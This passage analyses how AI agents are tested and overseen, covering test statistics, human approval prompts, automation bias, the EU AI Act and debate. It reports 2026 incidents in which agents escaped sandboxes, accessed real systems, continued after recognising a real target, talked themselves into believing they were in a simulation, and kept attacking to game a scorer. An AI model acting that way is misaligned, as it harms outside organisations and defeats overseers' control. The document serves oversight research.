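Testers may also try to predict rare failures from common ones. Butler and Finelli took data from a program whose probability of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 to about 0.0008 over six stages of repair. The fall was close to a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so they extended the line to the failure rate a flight system would need. They found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even if the trend continued that far, it would give engineers no practical way to reach the target, and nobody could test whether it does continue.

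They also showed how a test with no joint failures can lead to a false prediction. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours. But suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and a tester who took this as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of a thousand. A tester could make the same mistake with an agent and a judge model that share a blind spot.

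### When a test reaches real systems

A sandbox trial is harmless only if the sandbox is closed. In the summer of 2026, AI developers disclosed several cases in which the sandbox was not closed or a related assumption failed. All happened during tests of hacking ability, in which testers remove some safeguards to see what a model can do.

In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a sandbox that was meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they compromised parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, but OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. The company had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand, but those tests could not cover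 the flaws the agents used because nobody knew the flaws existed.

An internal team noticed agents on the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis at OpenAI's request, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

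OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems at three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that helped run the tests.

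| Model | Runs | Effect on real systems | When the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Reached several hundred rows of a company's production data | Recognised this in all four runs and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its harmful software package ran on 15 systems, one belonging to a security company | Considered the possibility, then decided it was still in a simulation |
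| Internal research model | 1 | Compromised one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic found these six runs among 141,006 in which a model could have accessed the internet. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had about a 64% chance of including none of the six. By the time of the disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

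In the case that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, by contrast, the testers had intentionally given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model, Claude Mythos 5, then took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the institute said that it found no resulting harm and that the model had not escaped its sandbox. A sealed network would have prevented the actions, but the testers had chosen to rely on the model to stay within its task.

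### Behaviour that depends on recognising a test

People who test an agent's behavior usually assume that it would behave the same way outside the test. The Mythos 5 run is evidence against this assumption. Early on, the model reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them to be part of the exercise.

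In that run, the model behaved worse because it believed it was in a test. Another model might behave better when it suspects a test, for example because it expects someone to grade its caution. In both cases, the tester measures how the model acts when it believes it is in a test, and the rate in real use may differ.

OpenAI's agents also acted on beliefs about the test. Many had already found the answer to their task by cheating, but they thought the scoring program would require evidence of a proper solution, so they kept attacking Hugging Face to get that evidence. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check for it, so days of dangerous activity did not improve their scores.

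These cases do not establish how often models recognise tests or how much recognising them changes behaviour. Anthropic warns that its three incidents were not a controlled comparison, and Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that its target was real. The assumption still matters. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. After 10,000 clean tests, only 1,000 provide evidence about its behaviour when it does not recognise a test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in that situation rises from 0.03% to 0.3%. If it recognises every test, the tests provide no such bound.

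### A different setup

Agents may also behave differently in use simply because they run with different instructions and software than in tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that measures how readily a model compromises infrastructure during the same hacking tasks. The instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce this tendency by a factor of more than 100. A rate measured in the bare research setup would therefore greatly overstate the danger to ChatGPT users, while the ChatGPT rate would understate the danger in OpenAI's own laboratory.

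Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in 1993. A program's reliability always depends on the environment in which it is used, and they knew of no way to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. A company that connects a model to its own tools creates a new environment, so neither of OpenAI's measurements directly applies there.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave too favourable a picture. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says that its auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". In its July disclosure, the company had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. But by the end of August, eSecurity Planet reports, it was also blaming the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

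### What the developers changed

Anthropic stopped external hacking tests of unreleased models for several weeks and its internal tests for a shorter time. By 31 August it had resumed external testing with new safeguards, according to Reuters. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic set new rules for outside testers and temporarily moved 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic has also added a test with a faulty setup and no permitted solution, where the only acceptable course is to stop.

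OpenAI found that impossible tasks were a large part of its problem. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the unauthorised message board they used during the attack. OpenAI is now training its models to report a broken task or stop safely. It has also strengthened the isolation of its sandboxes and continuously tests that isolation with simulated attacks. It kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to the more secure systems.

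OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company had already studied the incident and used it to improve its monitors, so this result may be a poor guide to how well they would catch a different kind of attack.

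### Claims that tests can refute

All these limits apply to showing that a system is safe. Showing that it is unsafe takes much less evidence. One harmful action disproves the claim that an agent never takes harmful actions. Ten thousand tests without a failure cannot establish that the failure rate is as low as one in a million, but a single failure in those tests would be strong evidence against that rate, because it would have only about a 1% chance of happening if the rate were that low.

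Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Engineers had hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently, so that several unreliable programs could form one very reliable system. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than there would be if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli wrote that in experiments on such models in very reliable software, "negative results are possible, but never positive results". This experiment refuted the assumption of independence for the programs tested, but if it had found no joint failures, engineers still could not have assumed independence at the much lower failure rates an aircraft needs.

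Developers also learn from failures what to repair, which may be more useful than a precise error rate. In its review, Anthropic found an open connection that nobody had known about, and a developer can close such a connection without knowing how often models would have used it. Faults in a model's behaviour are harder to repair with confidence, because training on the known cases may fix only those. Developers therefore need new tests after each repair, like the unseen attacks that Apollo used on auto mode's revised judge.

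## Human review of proposed actions

When a check escalates an action, a person reads a prompt and approves or refuses. Their approval means little unless they could have recognized a good reason to refuse and acted on it. For the branch deletion, the reviewer has to understand the command, including which branches its pattern matches, and foresee its effects, such as losing changes that exist nowhere else. They also need to know whose work is on those branches. And they have to be free to refuse, which they may not be if a deadline is an hour away and every refusal stops the agent.

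Most approval prompts make review difficult. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that the usual prompt shows a raw command on a single line, and that some products ask for permission without giving any context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions ran on automatic approval, for example because the user had switched the prompts off. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and some reports fall into both groups. An uninformative prompt might ask the user to approve `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

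A reviewer may be unable to judge an action even from the complete command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent later asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine. Only someone who knows how the agent made the file can tell that sending it breaks the user's instruction.

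### One dangerous prompt per session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest of the experiments on how well people catch dangerous commands. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Auto mode's judge model also assessed the same commands.

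| Who stopped the command | Commands | Share of 1,053 |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, in total | 143 | 13.6% |
| Judge model, in total | 937 | 89.0% |
| Judge model but not the tester | 800 | 76.0% |
| Tester but not the judge model | 6 | 0.6% |

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the judge's rate stayed the same. Most of the misses can't be due to fatigue, because even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but part of it may come from differences between testers. Anthropic's post doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous prompt appeared, so the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

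The study had enough testers that chance is a minor concern, and a 95% interval for the human detection rate is about 12% to 16%. The study's design matters more. Anthropic sells the product that did better in the comparison, and it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that a test environment contained nothing worth protecting.

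Each tester also saw only one dangerous event, a command whose danger was clear from its text. Judge models are better at catching this kind of danger than the kind that depends on what the user authorised, where users have an advantage because they know what they meant. The post gives no false-alarm rate for the testers or the judge model in this experiment.

The study is good evidence that people who click through prompts in somebody else's project are a weak safety check. It is much weaker evidence about how well an engineer reviews a change to her own production server, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

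### Approving commands and rejecting plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported when it introduced auto mode. By June 2026, nearly half of command-line users had also written a standing rule to allow some shell commands without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

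A high approval rate alone can't show that users are clicking reflexively, although Anthropic suggests that a 97% rate means many are. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Users who refuse 3% would be refusing thirty times as many actions as that reviewer, and could still be approving every dangerous one. Frequent approval also doesn't show that users trust the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

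Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but users might reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as the wrong software library or a missing feature. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent has not started. To find out whether people catch more dangers in plans, a researcher would have to hide dangerous steps in some of them, as Anthropic did with the commands.

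Independent studies give some reason to doubt that human review is reliable. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with agents that planned a task, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, and then carried it out step by step. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users took part in carrying it out when necessary. But users easily trusted plans that only seemed plausible.

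In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of summarising what an agent had done, with 12 participants. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the overall process. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The participants were checking finished work, but a plan can also look reasonable and be carried out wrongly. "Delete merged branches that nobody has touched for 90 days" is a sensible plan, but the agent may still write a pattern that matches a colleague's branch. Reviewing plans is probably better for catching a wrong goal, but reviewers can only see a mistake in the execution by reading the command.

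### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a production database and 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had requested the action. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity.

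These percentages cover only sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data, so they are not rates of harm in ordinary use. Suppose 63 of every 100,000 sessions in each mode caused serious harm, and the pipeline flagged all of them. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions but 2,625 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because the agent does more between interruptions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally dangerous.

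Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised them in March not to treat auto mode as a replacement for careful review on high-stakes infrastructure. Users who followed that advice moved their riskiest work into the manual group. In addition, a model did the grading. If it applies the same standard of consent as the judge model, it will tend to pass the actions that the judge wrongly allowed. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but it is weaker evidence than the experiment.

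### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, first in settings such as aviation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Refusing a proposed command also takes more effort than approving it with one click, because the reviewer usually has to explain what to do instead.

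People can also look for errors and fail to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others misread evidence of the defect.

The bias is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with members of the public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. One group followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%. However, the study measured automation bias only as following wrong advice. The bias also includes failing to notice a problem that the machine did not mention, which is closer to what happens with a permission prompt.

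People also did far better than Anthropic's testers in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who ruled on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

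Several differences could explain the gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants had reason to stay alert. The whole study took about 11 minutes and began with questions about what people would want an assistant to do. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the main analyses in advance, but worked alone and without a formal ethics review.

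Some of the "misses" may not have been mistakes either. Of the 34 participants who approved every action individually, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. The call was not part of the task, but they may have welcomed it.

### Green's critique of oversight rules

Many laws treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the policies wrongly assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. Reviewers defer to algorithms too often, a tendency called automation bias that persists even after training.

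Green's second objection is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. An agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because it believes a person will catch the errors. When something goes wrong, the front-line employee who approved the decision gets the blame, although the agency and the vendor chose the system. The same could happen in a company that lets an agent work on its servers and cites the approval prompt in its defense after an accident.

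He proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify doing so and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public should be able to review that justification. This would stop agencies from relying on human reviewers without evidence, though it would not make the reviewers any better at their task.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the law classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, says that providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

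- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action in advance. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

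None of this applies yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that delayed it came into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new dates, given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, but one that tidies a company's code probably would not.

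Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's duty on automation bias will achieve much. The duty falls mainly on providers, although the bias also depends on the design of the whole process and on the work setting. Courts and regulators will also find it hard to enforce a requirement about awareness. A provider can easily show that its manual warns about automation bias, but someone who has read the warning may still approve a dangerous command. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that the usual methods of compliance testing do not suit a requirement for "effective" oversight. A direct test would be to plant errors in a reviewer's normal work and count how many they catch, as Anthropic's vendor did.

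### Fewer decisions, with more information

Reviewers might do better if they had fewer decisions to make. Anthropic's results support this, but Yan's do not. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model handled eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. These participants blocked 53.9% of the seven, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by participants who reviewed all 18 actions. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so filtering could still help over a long working day.

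Another group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. The share of overreaching actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in the group asked to approve every action. Most of the unwanted actions that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when asked, not because a rule allowed them. People were not more careful when they had fewer prompts to answer.

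Better information seems to help more. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
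| The same facts, arranged around the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice case, the last version showed that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. It did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the action with the instruction. The advantage over the plain log is uncertain. It was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The improvement over the short description was much larger. The researchers did not preregister the study and call its analyses exploratory.

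Reviewers also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% with the consequence compared with 8.3% with the short description. If 10 of 10,000 actions were dangerous, people reviewing all 10,000 at the last row's rates would catch seven or eight dangerous actions and refuse about 1,400 harmless ones. With danger that rare, they would probably refuse fewer harmless actions, but they might also catch fewer dangerous ones.

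The consequence shown to the reviewer also has to be correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind this display detected 89.2% of 120 violations. For the rest, a reviewer would have seen no warning sign in the summary. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts also show whether an action can be undone. For the branches, the prompt might show that the server has no backup of two of them.

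### Time, expertise and a second reviewer

Informed decisions take time. Anthropic says its users can face dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, and at 33 seconds each, 200 prompts would take a developer nearly two hours. Hindi (2025) reports in *Green* that Green made a similar observation about government reviewers, who often have many cases and a tight schedule. An organisation that wants careful review therefore has to reduce the number of cases or pay for the hours it takes.

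Expert reviewers may not help if their expertise is in the wrong subject. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed, and domain experts did worse than others in some scenarios. For the branch deletion, the most useful thing to know is who still needs the branches. The colleague who paused an experiment last week knows this, but a Git specialist from another team may not. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that hospitals must maintain their pathologists' skill at reading tissue samples even as AI does more of the work, because pathologists cannot oversee diagnoses they could not make themselves.

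A second reviewer helps if the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 60% of unwanted actions and refuses 6% of wanted ones, about the rates Yan measured, and either can stop an action. If their errors were independent, together they would catch 84% of unwanted actions and refuse about 12% of wanted ones. In practice, both would read the same prompt, and each might relax because the other is checking. The rule for biometric identification reduces this risk by requiring two separate confirmations.

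### AI advice and debate

An AI assistant could explain a command to the reviewer or point out what might go wrong. So far, this kind of help has improved the speed of review more reliably than its accuracy. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with only 12 participants, people found errors faster with the display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than they were without the display. The researchers also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

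Advice from a single AI system can also mislead. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which an adviser argued for an assigned answer that was correct only half the time. As advisers became more capable, judges agreed with them more often and became less accurate. An agent that explains its own command is in a similar position, because it is defending an answer it has already chosen.

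Debate is meant to correct this. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge, who may be a person, decides between them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard from a single adviser.

The latest results come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which describes five experiments with 507 people. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar development in science or technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser instead of a debate, accuracy did not improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after). When several people judged a debate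 and the researchers combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

The gains are real, but the final scores are low given that guessing would score 50%. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which made the task harder than usual. Discussion between judges was less dependable than voting. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one. AI judges benefited less than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

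In earlier work that Carro and colleagues summarise, debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Otherwise it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. A user approving an agent's actions is in a similar position to the judge who cannot read the text, because the agent has seen files and outputs that the user has not. A second model with the same access as the agent could argue against the deletion and mention the colleague's paused experiment. But debates in the new study ran to as many as 600 words, which take two or three minutes to read, so holding one for every command would be impractical. The experiments also used questions with a correct answer, and the question of whether a loss is acceptable may not have one.

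### Consent, accountability and legitimacy

Even if judge models become much better than people at spotting dangerous commands, asking a person would still matter, partly because approval authorises an action as well as predicting whether it is acceptable. When the user ticks three branches on a list, she authorises a deletion that was unauthorised a minute earlier. A judge model can only estimate whether she would agree, and even a very accurate estimate is not consent. Similarly, a shop that correctly guesses what a customer wants may not charge her card before she orders.

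This argument supports only some approvals. A user who approves a pattern without seeing which branches it matches has not knowingly agreed to lose any particular branch. She also cannot consent on a colleague's behalf. The argument works best for decisions about the user's own money, messages and files, where the prompt makes clear what will happen.

Accountability is another reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two conditions for holding a person responsible for a system's behaviour. The system must respond to that person's reasons ("tracking"), and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understood it and could influence it ("tracing"). An engineer who reads the list of branches, removes one and approves the rest satisfies both. A user answering the sixtieth prompt of the afternoon could have pressed "refuse", but probably did not understand what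 the command would do. Naming that user in an incident report would create the appearance of accountability while the people who designed the process avoid it, as Green warned. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* notes that the AI Act requires records and monitoring but does not settle how people and AI systems share responsibility for a joint decision.

Legitimacy concerns the people a decision affects. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on whoever operates the system, and asks whether the person subject to a decision can still understand, question and change it. A prompt on the user's screen does not let the colleague do any of these things. She would benefit more from a message before the deletion, a month to restore the branch, and a named person to complain to. These measures do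 not depend on anyone spotting a dangerous command in time.

None of these reasons requires a prompt for every action. People can consent in advance to a rule, or to letting a judge model decide if they know roughly how often it errs. In Yan's experiment, most of the participants who wrote standing rules preferred to keep the choice open, and that group approved two thirds of the unwanted actions it was asked about. A developer who reads about auto mode's miss rates and leaves it on has arguably given more meaningful consent to the risk to her own files than one who clicks "approve" 200 times a day. But she has not consented for her colleagues, who may not know that a judge model is deciding which actions to allow on their branches.

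## Combining imperfect checks and deciding what risk to accept

A system can combine rules, a judge model and a human reviewer. The designer still has to work out how many dangerous actions will get through, which depends partly on how many the agent proposes.

Suppose 20 of an agent's next 10,000 actions are dangerous. That number is an assumption. If a judge model has the error rates that Anthropic reported for auto mode, 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms, the average result is:

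| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | 3.4 | 9,940.1 | 9,943.5 |
| Blocked | 16.6 | 39.9 | 56.5 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The judge allows about 3 dangerous actions. It blocks about 57 actions, of which about 17 are dangerous. About 70% of the blocks are false alarms, despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by 499 to 1. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, about 98% of the blocks would be false alarms.

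The number of actions a check blocks is weak evidence that it works. Anthropic reports that auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". A check that blocked only harmless actions could produce the same figure.

The judge's approval is more informative. Of all proposed actions, 1 in 500 is dangerous, compared with about 1 in 2,900 of those the judge allows. But the 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the judge could plausibly allow from 2 to 6 dangerous actions.

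### When a second check helps

Software that blocks an action when either of two checks flags it misses fewer dangerous actions than it would with one check, but raises more false alarms. Requiring both checks to flag the action reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through, as happened with auto mode's second pass.

When either check can block, the pair's miss rate is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

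The chance that both checks miss an unsafe action equals the product of their individual miss rates only if their errors are independent. This means the second check is equally likely to miss an unsafe action whether or not the first check caught it.

In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers were less likely to stop dangerous commands that the judge model had missed. They stopped 14.6% of the commands the judge caught but only 5.2% of those it missed, which suggests that some commands looked harmless to both. The judge missed 116 commands and the testers stopped 6 of those, so adding the testers raises detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers stopped 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, so if the errors had been independent, they would have caught about 16 of the judge's misses.

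The overlap explains only part of the disappointing result. Even with independent errors, the testers would have raised detection to 90.5%, because they approved most of the dangerous commands. They were also paid testers reading single prompts, often after many others, in a project that wasn't theirs. An expert with time to investigate might do much better. Suppose she misses 10% of dangerous commands overall. If her errors were independent of the judge's, the two would together miss 1.1%. If she missed half of the commands the judge missed, they would together miss 5.5%. A team would have to test her on commands the judge missed to find out which figure is closer.

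Two checks that have nothing in common can still make the same errors, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are obvious and each check misses 1% of them, while the other half are subtle and each check misses 33%. Each check then misses 17% overall. Multiplying the two overall rates gives an expected 2.9% of dangerous actions missed by both checks. But even if their errors are independent within each half, both checks miss 5.45%, nearly twice as many.

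A second check can also make things worse if it can overrule the first. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 commands the judge caught. If users overruled the judge as often, they would undo about 14 of its 17 correct blocks, and about 18 of the 20 dangerous actions would run. Users might be more careful after reading a refusal, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

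With the best prompt display that Hossain and colleagues tested, reviewers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests and 85.8% of harmless ones. At those rates, about 7 of the 20 dangerous actions would run, up from 3, and about 6 harmless actions would stay blocked, down from 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a harmful action is than a false alarm.

### Comparing harm with the cost of blocking

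Let p be the probability that an action causes harm, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of blocking it. Allowing the action costs p × L on average. Blocking it costs C, assuming that the block prevents the harm. The cheaper choice is therefore to block when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L

For the branch deletion, suppose there is a 4% chance that someone still needs one of the branches. Blocking costs $10, because the user has to go through a list and tick the branches to delete. The loss depends on whether anyone can restore them:

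| | The server archives deleted branches | No other copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if someone needs a branch | $100, for an hour or two of work | $20,000, for weeks of work |
| Expected loss if allowed | $4 | $800 |
| Block if the probability of harm exceeds | 10% | 0.05% |
| Decision at 4% | Allow | Block |

The same command on the same server gets opposite answers, although the chance of a mistake is identical.

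The rule also applies to overrides. With the better display, letting users overrule the judge would allow about 34 more harmless actions and about 4 more harmful ones. This is worthwhile only if a harmful action is less than about 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Here it is 10 times as bad with the archive and 2,000 times as bad without it, so users should not be able to overrule the judge in either case, and certainly not on deletions that nobody can undo.

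Designers can also change C. In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. Anthropic notes that if every block ended the session, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would be a serious problem on long tasks. A check can be more cautious when its blocks disrupt the task less.

### Why undo can matter more than judgment

Suppose the judge approves the deletion. If its published error rates apply to this kind of action, the probability of harm falls from 4% to

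(0.04 × 0.17) / (0.04 × 0.17 + 0.96 × 0.996) ≈ 0.7%

Without an archive, the expected loss is still about $141, far more than the $10 it costs to ask. Halving the judge's miss rate would only reduce the loss to about $71. The miss rate would have to fall to about 1.2% before the judge's approval was enough to act without asking. By the rule of three, confirming such a rate would take about 250 dangerous test cases without a miss, nearly five times as many as Anthropic had.

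With the existing judge, an archive reduces the expected loss to about 71 cents. The archive has to stay out of the agent's reach, but it doesn't have to be perfect. If one restoration in 100 failed, the expected loss would be about $2. A team can also test an archive by restoring some branches, which is much easier than testing whether a judge understands consent.

A delay can work similarly. The server could hide the branches today, notify everyone who has worked on them, and delete them next week. This gives the colleague with the paused experiment a chance to object.

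Undoing an action does little once information has left the organization. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode stopped it. If the report had been published, deleting the page would not have recalled any copies, so only a check or a delay before publication could have helped.

### Where the calculation breaks down

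The decision rule requires a probability of harm, but often nobody has a good estimate of it. If a team can say only that the probability is between 0.01% and 4%, the rule could either allow or block the irreversible deletion, because the deletion's threshold is 0.05%. The team could use a cautious upper estimate, but that can block almost every action.

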